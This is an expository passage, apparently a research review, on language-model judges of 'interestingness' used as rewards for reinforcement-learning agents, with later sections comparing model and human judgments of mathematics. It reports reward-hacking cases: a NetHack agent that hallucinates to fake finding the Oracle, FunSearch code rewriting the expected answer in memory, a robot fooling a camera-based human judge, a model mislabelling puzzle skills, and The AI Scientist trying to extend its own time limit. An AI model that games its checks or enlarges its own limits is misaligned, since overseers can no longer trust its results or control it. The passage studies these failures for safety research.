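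Klissarov and colleagues found that the agent trained on the score hurried down the dungeon, collecting gold on each new level, although it was often too weak for the monsters there. The agent trained only on the judge's ratings killed more monsters, gained more experience levels and stayed alive longer. The agent trained on both did not survive as long as that one, but it used its fighting skills to go deeper and collect more gold. In *Motif*, a summary on the website of the research institute Mila, the group concludes that Motif's reward "encourages survival".

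That conclusion leaves open whether Llama 2 rated survival highly or the agent stayed alive only to collect rewards for other things.

The training set-up gives the agent a strong reason of the second kind. According to the code that Klissarov and colleagues released, when the agent learns from the judged reward alone, a game ends only if the agent dies, and the agent then collects no more reward from that game. Suppose an agent that stays alive can expect future rewards of 50 after discounting, and a fight would add 1.5 but carries a 5% risk of death. The risk reduces the expected reward by 2.5, more than the fight adds, so the agent should avoid the fight even if the judge's scores take no account of survival.

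This argument works only if the rewards are mostly positive, because an agent that expected to lose reward by living on would do better to die. The group doesn't state whether the median rating, which serves as the threshold, was above or below zero. Rewards could be negative only if it was below, in which case captions rated between the median and zero brought a penalty of at most 1, because a median always lies within one standard deviation of the mean. The typical agent still had something to gain by staying alive, because the captions at or above the median have an average rating of at least zero.

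But the agent trained on the score also lost its future reward when it died, and it survived less, so losing future reward can't explain the difference by itself. The two rewards also differ in how much the agent gains by taking risks. If going down a level earned 5 instead of 1.5, the agent in the example should accept the 5% risk. The game's score rewards every new level, along with the gold found there. Motif's reward for "You descend the stairs." falls to an eighth the second time and a twenty-seventh the third time. The rule about repetition could therefore explain much of the Motif agent's longer survival, because it makes hurrying downwards less rewarding even if Llama 2 rates descent highly.

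There is also some evidence that Llama 2 was scoring survival. The highest-rated captions included "You feel healthy!" and two messages offering the player a corpse to eat, while the lowest-rated included messages about feeling hungry, feeling weak and collapsing under a heavy load. However, Llama 2 also tended to rate longer messages higher, and one of the top captions was about a monster biting the player, probably rated highly because it also included a successful hit. The low ratings also had little effect on the agent because the threshold turned them into zeros, so a hunger warning reduced its reward no more than bumping into a wall did.

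The agent that received a reward of 1 for every message could help settle the question. Its reward was never negative and reflected no judgment about survival, so its lifespan would show how much caution the set-up produces without a judge. The group reports this agent's task performance, but not how long it survived.

### What the prompt had already asked for

The released code also shows which prompt the main experiments used. It instructed Llama 2 to prefer agents that maximise the score, and gave killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the stairs as examples. The prompt therefore specified the agent's pursuit of monsters and gold directly, and its growing experience indirectly, since experience comes mostly from killing monsters.

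Although the prompt doesn't mention survival or equipment, a runed dagger was among the top captions. Without the penalty for repetition, the agent got stuck in endless attempts to obtain armour and weapons that its set of actions didn't allow it to use. Llama 2's explanations suggest why equipment scored well. In one comparison it chose a message about a staircase and an orcish helmet, explaining that the helmet might help the player fight, which would help with killing monsters and collecting treasure. Equipment was thus scored as a means to goals that were written into the prompt. Omohundro and Bostrom expected capable agents to reason this way, but here Llama 2 did the reasoning and the agent only had to follow the reward.

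Klissarov and colleagues also tried a prompt without the sentence about score, monsters, gold and stairs. The agent still reached a good score using the judge's ratings alone, though it was clearly lower than with the hints. So Llama 2 could identify good play without those hints. The group didn't repeat the lifespan comparison with this prompt.

Even this prompt isn't neutral enough to detect a scored drive, because it still asked for progress towards the goal of NetHack and left Llama 2 to supply that goal from what it had read. When asked about the game in general, Llama 2 wrote that players must manage their food, water and health. While comparing captions under the prompt with hints, it added "avoiding death" to the goal without being asked to. Ratings from such a prompt mostly reflect what people have written about playing NetHack well, so they can't show whether the model would prefer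 survival in a setting where nobody had written a guide.

Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, ran Motif in a setting that gave the judging model much less information. In the grid world BabyAI, a language model compared descriptions of what an agent saw and did, without being given the agent's mission. It still referred to a goal or task in 78.8% of its answers. In one pair, the surroundings were identical, but the agent did nothing in one description and tried to pick up an object in the other. The model preferred doing nothing because it assumed that the agent's mission was to go somewhere. A reward network trained on such answers predicted new ones correctly only 50.2% of the time, no better than chance.

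Dai and colleagues conclude that preferences can't guide an agent whose goal the judge doesn't know. Their result may not apply to games like NetHack, where killing a monster or opening a door helps with most goals, whereas in BabyAI turning left can be right or wrong depending on the mission. They also used only 5,000 pairs, and Motif's performance in NetHack collapsed when Klissarov and colleagues cut its data to a few tens of thousands. But the invented missions show anyone testing a judge's preferences that a model may still assume a goal when the prompt doesn't give one.

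### Changing the drives with a sentence

Because the ratings depend on the prompt, a designer can change what an agent is rewarded for by changing a few words. Klissarov and colleagues wrote three instructions, each asking for one kind of behaviour and ruling out others. The table compares the resulting agents with an agent trained on ratings from the prompt without hints.

| Instruction to the judge | Measure | Change | 95% interval |
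|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer gold, not combat or descent | Gold collected | +106% | 64% to 157% |
| Prefer descent, not combat or gold | Dungeon level reached | +17% | 9% to 26% |
| Prefer combat, not gold or descent | Monsters killed | +150% | 140% to 161% |

A short instruction in the prompt more than doubled the gold an agent collected. Evidence that an agent gathers resources therefore means little unless we know the prompt that produced its reward. The gain in descent may have been smaller because each level is harder to survive than the last, while gold and weak monsters are available near the start.

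Each player starts with a pet, and under the usual prompt, messages about attacking it were among the lowest rated. When the prompt instructed the model to prefer combat, "Really attack the little dog?" was among the messages that rose most in the ranking.

Treatment of the pet is also one of the clearest differences between agents trained on the judged reward and those trained on the score. An agent trained on the score killed its pet in 99.4% of games, because this earns points and stops the pet from killing monsters that the agent could have killed itself. Agents trained on Motif's reward did so in 33.4% of games, though this varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points. Thorstad's objection about scruples would predict this kind of effect, since a judge trained on human writing may dislike some acts that would help the agent. But the agent itself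 had little reason to attack, because messages about harming the pet were rated low and brought it no reward.

### Rewards for opening doors

Several of Motif's top captions describe events that matter mainly for what may follow, such as a door opening, a boulder moving out of the way, or the player finding a hidden passage. Klissarov and colleagues call the rewards for these events anticipatory. A novelty bonus rewards the agent only when it sees the new room, and the agent must then learn that the door led there. Motif rewards the agent as soon as the door opens, because Llama 2 has learned from its training text that there is likely to be something behind it.

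Scoring states with a model makes learning easier, since the agent doesn't have to connect a reward with an action it took many steps earlier. The paper compares the judged reward to a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a state. The rating also approximates a state's average value across later goals, because an open door, for example, is useful whether the player is looking for gold, monsters or the stairs.

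The ratings from the steering experiment fit this interpretation. When instructed to prefer gold, Llama 2 ranked messages about coins higher, along with the question "In what direction?", which appears when a player is about to open a door. When instructed to prefer descent, it again ranked this question higher, as well as "You can see again.", which appears when a player's blindness ends. Neither instruction mentions doors or eyesight, but Llama 2 ranked these messages higher because opening doors and being able to see help a player reach the goals.

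Opening doors and moving boulders are also small acts of control over the environment, and the usual prompt mentions neither, so they are weak evidence that the model's scores favor control. But a player needs to open doors to find the stairs, so the preference could again come from the goals in the prompt. A stronger test would include acts that change the dungeon without opening a new path, such as closing doors or rearranging boulders.

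The agent receives anticipatory rewards whether or not the expected discovery follows. It could open a door, collect the reward and never look at what is behind the door. Motif limits this problem by dividing the reward by the message's count, so the same door message soon earns almost nothing.

### Collecting the ratings during training

Motif's judged reward partly depends on the game's score. The captions came from agents that had trained for a billion steps to raise that score, so a designer would already need a workable reward to collect them. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) removed this requirement in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*. Their system, ONI, sends captions from the agent's own play to a language model while the agent is still learning.

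The game runs far too fast for the model to rate every screen. In a run of two billion steps, which took about 20 hours, Llama 3.1 8B rated about 810,000 captions, or 0.04% of the screens. ONI therefore needs to reuse the ratings, and the group tried three ways of doing so.

- Retrieval. The model labels a caption as helpful or unhelpful, and the system stores the label. A helpful caption earns 1 each time it appears. An unhelpful or unlabelled one earns 0.
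- Classification. A small network learns to predict these labels, including for captions the model has never rated. The agent earns 1 if the network puts the probability of "helpful" above one half.
- Ranking. The model compares pairs, as in Motif, but the reward network keeps learning as new comparisons arrive.

All three versions of ONI divide the reward by the cube of the count. None produces negative rewards; the ranking version avoids them by setting its threshold at zero. An ONI agent that can expect more reward therefore always has an induced reason to stay alive.

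The classification version matched Motif on the score and descent tasks and did somewhat worse at finding the Oracle. Progress was measured by experience level, dungeon level, gold and the number of places explored, and when the classification version learned from the judged reward alone, it beat Motif on three of these four. The measures did not include lifespan, so ONI doesn't show whether the longer lifespan of Motif's agent would recur. With only 1% of the ratings, retrieval did much worse, but classification did about as well as before.

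Retrieval and classification use simple labels, so a few gold pieces earn the same reward as several hundred, as Zheng and colleagues point out. An agent trained this way has a reason to find gold often but no reason to look for a large treasure. The interest in gold again came from the prompt, which included Motif's sentence about monsters, gold and stairs, and added examples in which gaining experience and picking up five gold pieces were "extremely helpful".

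The group also tested a much simpler system, which kept Du and colleagues' similarity reward but removed the language model. A program adds up the word vectors in each caption, compares the sum with that of one fixed sentence about killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the stairs, and again divides the reward by the cube of the count. This agent came close to Motif and ONI on most tasks. Without the division, it failed completely on all three tasks the group tried.

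The early part of NetHack may require little judgment. Klissarov and colleagues found that rewarding every message equally was not enough, but rewarding similarity to a sentence about the goal can apparently supply most of what is missing. People wrote that sentence, so they chose the drives it encouraged. The language model became necessary when the instructions were more complicated. The word-matching system produced agents that behaved almost identically when given the goals "collect gold but do not kill monsters" and "kill monsters but do not collect gold", because both contain much the same words. ONI's agents behaved according to the goal they were given.

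The size of the judge also matters less than Motif first suggested. Klissarov and colleagues found that larger Llama 2 models produced better rewards, with the 70-billion-parameter model giving the highest success rate on the descent task. Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1, released in 2024, and found no significant difference between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models on the score or Oracle tasks. A larger model seems to add little once a smaller one can recognise signs of progress in NetHack.

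### Judging images

Most environments don't describe their events in words, so *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to compare images. The experiments used a simulated robot arm at a desk with buttons, blocks, a ball and a drawer, and two small dungeon games built from NetHack. In one game the agent must use a key to unlock a room, and in the other it must find a key and open a chest.

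An agent seeking surprising outcomes first explores each environment and collects images. GPT-4 then judges which image in each pair is more interesting, and a network turns its answers into a reward, as in Motif. The method adds a world model, a network that predicts the results of the agent's actions. The world model also learns to predict this reward, so the agent can estimate how interesting an imagined situation is without producing an image of it.

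SENSEI combines this predicted interest, $\hat r^{\mathrm{sem}}$, with a measure of uncertainty, $r^{\mathrm{dis}}$. Eight small networks each predict what will happen next, and the more they disagree, the higher the uncertainty. The balance depends on how interesting the current situation is. In the game with the locked room, leaving aside some rescaling, the reward was

$$r=\begin{cases}0.3\,\hat r^{\mathrm{sem}}+r^{\mathrm{dis}} & \text{in the most interesting 10\% of situations,}\\ \hat r^{\mathrm{sem}}+0.1\,r^{\mathrm{dis}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

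An agent in an empty corner, with an interest of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.5, earns a reward of 0.25, mostly from interest. Next to the key, with an interest of 0.9 and the same uncertainty, it earns 0.77, mostly from uncertainty. If it just stands there, the networks soon learn to predict what happens, and when the uncertainty reaches 0.05, the reward has fallen to 0.32. The agent can then earn more by trying something new, such as picking up the key. As in Intelligent Go-Explore, the agent first goes somewhere promising and then explores from there.

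In both dungeon games, SENSEI's agent picked up keys, opened doors and reached the exit or opened the chest more often than an agent that sought only uncertainty. At the desk, it touched most objects more often than the uncertainty-seeking agent, which mainly stretched its arm. The world model SENSEI learned also helped with later tasks. In the game with the locked room, an agent that reused it learned to reach the exit with roughly a hundredth of the practice a standard method needed, not counting the 500,000 steps of exploration.

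### The agent that would not open the chest

Sancaktar and colleagues also trained an agent on GPT-4's ratings alone. In the chest game, the agent often found the key and carried it to the chest, but hovered there and rarely opened it. GPT-4 had rated standing at the chest with the key as interesting, and opening the chest ended the game.

Suppose each step beside the chest earns 0.5 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. With plenty of time left, staying there has a discounted return of about $0.5/(1-0.99)=50$. Opening the chest ends the game, so it earns at most one more reward. The agent therefore had an incentive to prolong the game, although GPT-4 had never compared a long game with a short one. This is a clearer case of an induced drive than the long life of Motif's agent. Staying alive is part of playing NetHack well, so the judge might favour it for that reason, but prolonging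 the game at the chest meant failing to finish it.

The same behaviour shows a problem with anticipatory rewards. The chest was interesting because of what the agent could do next, but the agent earned more reward for being about to do it than for doing it. Adding uncertainty to the reward largely solved this, because hovering soon becomes predictable. A similar problem appeared at the desk, where the agent trained on ratings alone kept to the buttons, the drawer and one block within easy reach, and largely ignored objects further away.

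### What GPT-4 preferred at the desk

The prompt for the dungeon games stated that finding and collecting items was crucial, so any interest in keys came from the prompt. The first prompt for the desk was just as explicit, telling GPT-4 that holding or pushing an object, pressing a button, opening the drawer and stacking things were interesting, and that keeping the arm away from the desk was not.

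A second version gave GPT-4 no such list, but showed it a picture of the desk and asked what would be useful and interesting for the agent to explore. GPT-4 suggested grasping objects, pressing buttons to see what happened and completing tasks such as sorting. It then used this answer to compare the images, and the resulting agent handled objects about as often as the one with the detailed prompt. This is better evidence than Motif's result with doors that a model's scores can give an agent a drive towards control, because nobody had told GPT-4 that moving things was interesting.

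This evidence is limited because the prompt asked for useful behaviour, and a robot arm at a desk can do little except move objects or wave about. The group also selected the image pairs using hand-written rules that treated contact with objects as interesting, in order to get clear contrasts. GPT-4 could not favour anything else, such as leaving a tidy arrangement alone. The robot also can't die, run out of energy or keep anything between attempts, so the experiment provides no evidence about survival or wealth.

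The ratings were also noisy. For the detailed prompt, GPT-4 judged 200,000 pairs from two camera angles and gave the same answer from both only 69.7% of the time. Some disagreements arose because objects were hidden in one view. The agent handled objects more often when the hand-written rules replaced GPT-4 as the judge, so GPT-4's mistakes probably hurt the agent's performance. In the dungeon games, GPT-4 sometimes refused to rate the images. The group suspected that the hero's horned helmet looked demonic, so they dressed him as a tourist in a Hawaiian shirt and straw hat.

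The agent's preferences also depended on which images GPT-4 compared. The first explorer's arm movements often hit the sliding cabinet and an upright block, and an agent trained on hand-written ratings of those images concentrated on the same two objects. When the images came from a more skilled explorer, the agent paid more attention to the ball, the drawer and the other block. Ratings can favour an event only if an earlier agent has produced it, so an agent may lack a drive because the data contained no example of the relevant behaviour. Sancaktar and colleagues suggest having the model rate new images from SENSEI's own exploration, which would gradually extend the range of events SENSEI can reward.

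### Rewarding improvement instead of a state

Some later systems change what the score applies to. *RetroAgent* (2026) describes a system that reflects on each attempt at a task and scores how much progress it made. The intrinsic reward is the amount by which this score exceeds the best level that earlier groups of attempts had reached:

$$r^{\mathrm{i}}=\max(0,\ \phi-\phi_{\text{best}}).$$

If the best level so far is 0.6, an attempt scored at 0.7 earns 0.1, even if it eventually fails. Once the best level has risen to 0.7, another attempt like it earns nothing. An agent hovering beside a chest would soon stop earning this reward because it would no longer be improving. The formula gives intrinsic reward directly for self-improvement, which Motif and SENSEI reward only indirectly. However, the score measures progress on a set task, not how interesting a state is.

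*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) describes a system that learns how to score interestingness. Each candidate scoring method is a short program that rates a new mathematical object, such as a definition, in the context of the theory built so far. The agent receives the rating as intrinsic reward, and the system searches for the program whose ratings lead to the most extrinsic reward in the long run. Motif and SENSEI instead fix the reward network before the agent starts learning from it, so a preference that the judge picked up from people stays in the reward even if it doesn't help the agent. A search over scoring programs would tend to discard such a preference, and to keep a preference for general-purpose tools only if those tools led to more discoveries that earn extrinsic reward.

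## Reported cases of judged rewards going wrong

SENSEI's agent hovered beside a chest because GPT-4's ratings rewarded it for staying there. Motif's ratings were mostly sensible, but they helped an agent exploit a mistake in another reward.

### The hallucinated Oracle

In NetHack's Oracle task, the game gives a reward of 50 when the player finds the Oracle, deep in the dungeon. Klissarov and colleagues trained agents on this reward together with Motif's judged reward. The agents succeeded about 30% of the time, the first meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations. But the group found that the agents almost never went past the first level and had learned another way to get the reward.

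1. Stay alive for thousands of turns, until a yellow mold appears. This monster's body contains a hallucinogen.
2. Kill the mold.
3. Eat its corpse straight away. The player then hallucinates, and monsters take on the appearance of other creatures in the game.
4. Find another monster and stay near it without attacking, even if it attacks first.
5. Survive until the monster happens to look like the Oracle. The program that checks for success goes by the appearance of nearby characters, so it counts the task as complete.

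The fourth step is surprising because the judged reward encourages fighting, but the sizes of the two rewards help explain it. With the group's weights, finding the Oracle counted for 500, while a message rated 1.5 counted for 0.15 the first time it appeared. Finding the Oracle once by accident would far outweigh the judged reward from a few fights, so training would reinforce whatever the agent had done just before.

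### Misalignment by composition

Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, in which an agent behaves badly when it learns from a combination of rewards, although each reward alone leads to acceptable behaviour. The agent trained only on the game's reward did not find the trick.

The judged reward taught the agent the skills the trick requires. It rewarded killing monsters, two of its top-rated messages were prompts to eat a corpse, and agents trained on it alone stayed alive longer. This tendency to survive looks harmless in ordinary play, but it gave the agent time to wait for a yellow mold.

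The name may overstate the role of the combination. The game's own check was already faulty, because it didn't distinguish the Oracle from a monster that looked like one. The agent trained on the game's reward alone didn't cheat, but that doesn't show this reward was safe. That agent made no meaningful progress on the task and may not have been good enough at the game to discover the flaw.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the case, gives a success rate of 40%, and reports a guess that Motif's stronger exploration exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game. If so, other methods that kept an agent alive and active for long enough might also have found the trick. Seeking out messages was not enough, since an agent rewarded equally for every message made no meaningful progress either. Agents found the Oracle much more consistently with ratings from the largest Llama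 2 model than with those from the two smaller ones. Klissarov and colleagues don't report whether most of those successes also came from hallucination. If most did, a better judge made the exploit more likely.

### Two checks on the result

The group first changed the rule for success so that the agent had to stand beside the Oracle while not hallucinating. Motif's agent still solved the task, though less often. It could therefore learn to find the real Oracle, but hallucinating had been an easier way to get the reward.

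For the second check, the group restored the original rule and reworded the prompt that Llama 2 used to compare messages. They replaced the word "descriptions" with "messages", asked for a comment on uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show improvement towards the goal. Although a person would take the two prompts to mean much the same, an agent trained with the new ratings learned to go down the dungeon and look for the Oracle, as intended.

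The new wording did not remove the flaw, because the game would still have rewarded the agent for hallucinating the Oracle. When Klissarov and colleagues trained agents to raise the game's score, the two prompts produced no significant difference in performance, so testing on that ordinary task alone would not have shown which prompt was safer.

This sensitivity also makes the cause harder to identify. The prompt changes the preferences, which change the reward, which changes what the agent happens to discover during training. The group leaves this chain to future research, so we don't know which ratings led one agent to the mold and the other to the stairs.

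### When the judge makes the mistake

*AI Finds A Way* contains 26 such cases from the work of more than 100 researchers, including 16 that had not been described before. A single case proves that a problem can occur, and similar cases in very different systems suggest that it isn't a quirk of one program. But we can't estimate from the collection how often such problems occur, because Dharna and colleagues chose surprising cases and nobody counted the uneventful experiments. Most of the cases also lack a second run with one thing changed, which would identify a cause.

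The flaw in Motif's case was in the game's check. Other cases in the collection involve faulty judges, but those judges rated things other than interestingness.

Researchers at OpenAI accidentally trained a language model for too long with rewards from a network that scored text for positive sentiment. The model steered every story towards a wedding party, whatever its opening, and at least once it ended the story and began an unrelated one about a wedding. Paul Christiano, who led the team, suggested that a weak predictor of sentiment is more confident about weddings than about other happy events, which gives weddings the highest expected score. Motif's ratings could fail in a similar way because they reflect how consistently the judge prefers one message to another. The top-rated message may just be the one the judge prefers most consistently, rather than the most interesting one.

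Rainbow Teaming searches for prompts to which a language model gives unsafe replies. At first, a classifier scored each reply by the probability that it was unsafe. The search found prompts so unusual that the classifier began to label safe replies as unsafe, and the archive filled up with prompts that didn't produce unsafe replies. The researchers replaced the classifier with a judge that compares replies, which was harder to exploit. This change may help less with Motif and SENSEI, where the judge already makes comparisons but the agent still learns from a score.

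In ACES, one language model writes programming puzzles and another labels the skills each puzzle requires. The system tries to collect puzzles for every combination of ten skills. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model added comments that falsely described simple scripts as requiring skills such as tree traversal. The second model copied these descriptions into its labels, so the collection looked far more varied than it was. The researchers solved this by showing the second model only the code.

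Dharna and colleagues describe the first model as lying. But it had been prompted to write puzzles with those skills, so it may have described the puzzle it was supposed to write and then failed to write it. Either way, a judge that relies on another model's descriptions can make this mistake. OMNI-EPIC could be vulnerable because a language model describes the tasks that its judge compares. Motif is less vulnerable because its messages come from the game, and the agent has little ability to compose new ones.

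### The AI Scientist and its time limit

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) describes a system that carries out small machine-learning studies, from idea to finished paper, for less than $15 each. A language model proposes ideas and scores each one for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. The system then discards ideas too similar to published work. A coding assistant plans and runs the experiments, and the system writes up the results and reviews its own paper.

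When experiments exceeded the group's time limit, the system also sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. This looks like a small example of the resource acquisition that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

Nothing in the published description suggests that the interestingness scores contributed to the attempts to gain time. The model gives those scores before the experiments begin. If an experiment runs out of time, the coding assistant receives the error and can try up to four times to fix the code. More time would solve the problem however interesting the idea was. The scores also aren't used to train the system's models, so they can't have rewarded earlier attempts to gain time.

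An indirect connection is still possible. If the model finds ambitious ideas more interesting, and ambitious ideas need longer experiments, a preference for interesting ideas would lead to more time-outs. Researchers could test this by giving the coding assistant high- and low-scoring ideas with similar expected running times and counting its attempts to extend the time limit. If the number of attempts were similar for both groups, any effect of the scores would have to come through the length of the experiments.

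These incidents don't show that research agents generally seek more time. The agents that Shi and colleagues studied in chip design left most of their time unused. Lu and colleagues report that the behaviour occurred in some cases but don't give a rate. They recommend running the system in a strict sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what its code can do. If the time limit were enforced outside the code that the system can edit, trying to extend it would be pointless, which would remove the drive to do so, whatever its cause.

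The scores could matter more in future versions. In UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Jeff Clune, a member of the group, describes a possible community of AI agents that endlessly build on earlier discoveries. A faulty judgment of interestingness would then affect many later projects as well as the one being judged.

### Updating the judge with human feedback

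When Zhang and colleagues proposed OMNI, they cited Goodhart's law and warned that any judge will show faults once a system optimises against it. In their example, a task generator is trained to produce tasks that the judge rates as interesting. Eventually, high ratings might no longer be a good sign that a task is interesting.

OMNI's experiments hardly test this warning, because the agent gets no reward for a high rating from the judge. Motif and SENSEI use the ratings as rewards, which tests their judges much more severely.

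As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose *Open-Endedness with Human Feedback*. Researchers would start with a foundation model that already has some sense of what people find interesting, have people evaluate its judgments, train it further on those evaluations, and repeat this as often as necessary. The idea comes from reinforcement learning with human feedback, in which a network learns a reward from people's choices between examples of behaviour that is easy to recognise but hard to define, such as a backflip.

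Nobody appears to have published a test of the full proposal, in which people keep correcting a judge of interestingness while an open-ended agent learns. Some projects have tried parts of it. ONI updates its reward network during training, but the feedback comes from a language model. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023) uses human feedback in a search for varied solutions. In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024), about 100 research group leaders rated AI-generated ideas. The paper cautions that scientists who call an idea interesting would not necessarily pursue it. Such ratings may therefore be a poor guide to what an agent should spend its time on.

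*AI Finds A Way* describes another case, in which a robot fooled a human judge. The person watched through a camera and judged whether the robot's claw was handling an object. The robot learned to put the claw between the camera and the object, which looked like success on the screen. Dharna and colleagues also argue that retraining a model after each newly discovered exploit can't reliably prevent the next one.

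Better ratings would not have fixed the Oracle task either, because the faulty check was part of the game. Human feedback would not necessarily weaken the preferences a judge model has learned from people, such as those for survival and wealth. The people giving feedback would share these preferences, so they could correct the model's odd mistakes while leaving the preferences in place or even strengthening them.

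### Discounts, thresholds and separate checks

Designers can also limit how much an agent gains from a faulty rating, as Motif does by reducing the reward for repeated messages. Klissarov and colleagues found that weaker and stronger discounts worked about as well. But the count resets each game, so an agent can repeat a trick in the next one. The discount also applies only to the judged reward, and the hallucination trick had to work only once to earn the game's full reward.

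Thresholds remove small or unreliable rewards. An agent playing Pokémon Red, another case in the 2026 collection, earned a novelty reward whenever the screen differed enough from those it had stored. It stayed in the starting town, where moving flowers and water kept producing new screens. Its designer, Peter Whidden, raised the difference required for a reward, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. This fix was easy because the cause was visible and the unwanted differences were small. If an important change had looked equally small, the higher threshold would have removed the reward for it too.

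Motif's threshold, set at the median rating, reduces the noise from Llama 2's mistakes but also removes the penalties for low-rated messages. If the median is 0 and an action produces two messages, one rated 1 and the other −3, the action's total reward is −2 without the threshold and 1 with it. Removing a penalty can also help, as with "Everything looks SO boring now.", one of the lowest-rated messages. NetHack displays it when a hallucination ends, so a penalty for it would have given the agent a reason to keep hallucinating.

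A success check that is separate from the reward can catch an exploit if it uses different information. A record of the deepest level reached would have exposed the hallucination trick, because no player can meet the real Oracle on the first level. Systems such as OMNI-EPIC already keep their success check separate from their judgment of interestingness. But a separate check can also be wrong. The AI Scientist searches the literature to decide whether an idea is new. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) reports that the system classified all ten of its own ideas as novel, although at least one was a well-known technique. The paper attributes this to the system's reliance on keyword matching.

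The check also has to rely on something the agent can't manipulate. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs to solve mathematical problems, produced code that found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to one that was easier to match. In Minecraft, an agent learned to click on a recipe and close the menu too early, which made the item appear in its inventory without using up any materials. The agent received the reward for obtaining the item but couldn't use it. A better check would have required the agent to use the item, for example by building a pickaxe at its new crafting table.

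## Whether models and people find the same things interesting

A separate success check can catch an agent that exploits its judge, but it can't show whether the judge's ordinary ratings match human interest. Zhang and colleagues compared the judgments of GPT-3 and GPT-4 only with labels they had written themselves. Larger studies have compared model and human judgments of mathematics and research ideas. They show how well models reproduce human interest and, less directly, whether people find useful things more interesting, as they would if interest were an instrumental drive.

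### Theorems that mathematicians single out

In *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026), Silvère Gangloff studied Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in which a computer has checked every proof. Gangloff looked at which of the library's 237,115 hand-written theorems mathematicians had already singled out, rather than asking them for ratings. Mathematicians single out theorems in three ways.

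- Marking. The contributors who write a file list its main results at the top. They had marked 3,205 theorems.
- Listing. Curators keep four lists, including one of 100 famous theorems and one of topics for undergraduates.
- Naming. A comment calls the theorem by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem". This applies to 1,684 theorems.

The three sets overlap very little, so a pattern that appears in all of them is unlikely to come from the habits of one group.

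Gangloff then tried to predict these choices from measurable features. Some describe the statement, such as its length, its number of assumptions and how surprising a language model finds its wording. Others describe the proof, such as its length, the number of areas it draws on and the length of the chain of earlier results beneath it. For each way of singling out theorems, a statistical model learns how much weight to give each feature, and scores a theorem $x$ by

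$$I(x)=\sum_k w_k\,\varphi_k(x),$$

where $\varphi_k(x)$ is the theorem's percentile on feature $k$ within its area of mathematics and $w_k$ is the weight.

The judge was Qwen2.5-32B, a language model from 2024. It rated each theorem from 0 (a routine technical lemma) to 9 (a famous landmark). Gangloff removed the theorems' names so that the judge couldn't use them to recognise famous ones.

Gangloff compared the two methods by the probability that a theorem the mathematicians singled out ranks above one they didn't from the same area. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. For example, if the mathematicians singled out theorems A and B but not C, D or E, and a method ranks them A, C, B, D, E, there are six pairs to compare. Only B and C are in the wrong order, so the method scores 5/6, or 0.83.

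| Basis for the ranking | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Length of the chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All features of statement and proof | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge, given only the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

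The judge did much better than chance, though slightly worse than the features. Combining the two did best, so each method had some information the other lacked.

This comparison favours the features because they include the proof, so Gangloff also gave the judge the proofs for about 24,000 theorems. The judge then scored 0.761 to the features' 0.748 on marked theorems, 0.820 to 0.775 on listed ones and 0.794 to 0.812 on named ones. Only the difference on listed theorems was larger than the margin of error.

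Gangloff attributes the judge's lead over the features to knowledge of the canon, meaning the results that mathematicians teach, survey and treat as landmarks. The lead was about the same for every list, including the undergraduate topics, and the judge did worse than the features on named theorems. If the judge were just remembering famous statements, its lead should have been largest for landmark theorems and should have extended to named theorems. The distinction between knowing the canon and remembering statements is subtle, because a model learns the canon from textbooks that also contain the statements.

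Knowledge of the canon is of little use to an open-ended agent that produces something new. In a further, more encouraging experiment, Gangloff tested whether the judge could pick out the results that researchers chose to state in the introductions of their papers. The judge scored 0.674 on papers from 2010 to 2018 and 0.702 on papers posted after the model's release, which it can't have read. Its judgment therefore doesn't depend on having seen the paper.

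The judge had more trouble with close alternatives. For 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out, Gangloff had a language model write variants, such as special cases and weaker versions, and kept those that a program could prove. The judge ranked the original theorem above all its variants 34% of the time, compared with 21% for random choice. The features did no better, at 33%, once Gangloff had excluded clues from the surrounding text. Systems that invent their own tasks, such as OMNI-EPIC, often have to choose between similar candidates.

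### Problems and research ideas

Gangloff's mathematicians gave only a yes or no for each theorem. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 0 to 100, which also show how much people disagree. They recruited 63 people online, most of them not professional mathematicians, and asked each to rate how interesting and how difficult ten of 18 problems were. Sixteen of the problems came from American school competitions or were variations on competition problems, and the other two were controls, one of which was "What is 28 + 13?" Twelve language models rated the same problems, usually 20 times each.

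The models' average ratings agreed fairly well with people's. The group measured agreement by $R^2$, the share of the variation in one set of ratings that the other can account for. $R^2$ ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78 between models and people. It was 0.72 between two random halves of the human group, so the best models matched people about as well as people matched one another. These figures are imprecise because there were only 18 problems, and including one as dull as the sum may have raised them.

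The models did much worse at reproducing the spread of opinion. Suppose three people rate a problem 20, 50 and 80, and a model rates it 50 three times. The averages match, but two of the model's ratings would each have to move 30 points to match the human ones, an average of 20 points per rating. This average is called the Wasserstein distance. Two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart. Mistral 7B, one of the smallest models, came closest to people at 12.4 points. The other eleven models were 15.6 to 21.9 points away, and the much more capable GPT-5 was at 21.2.

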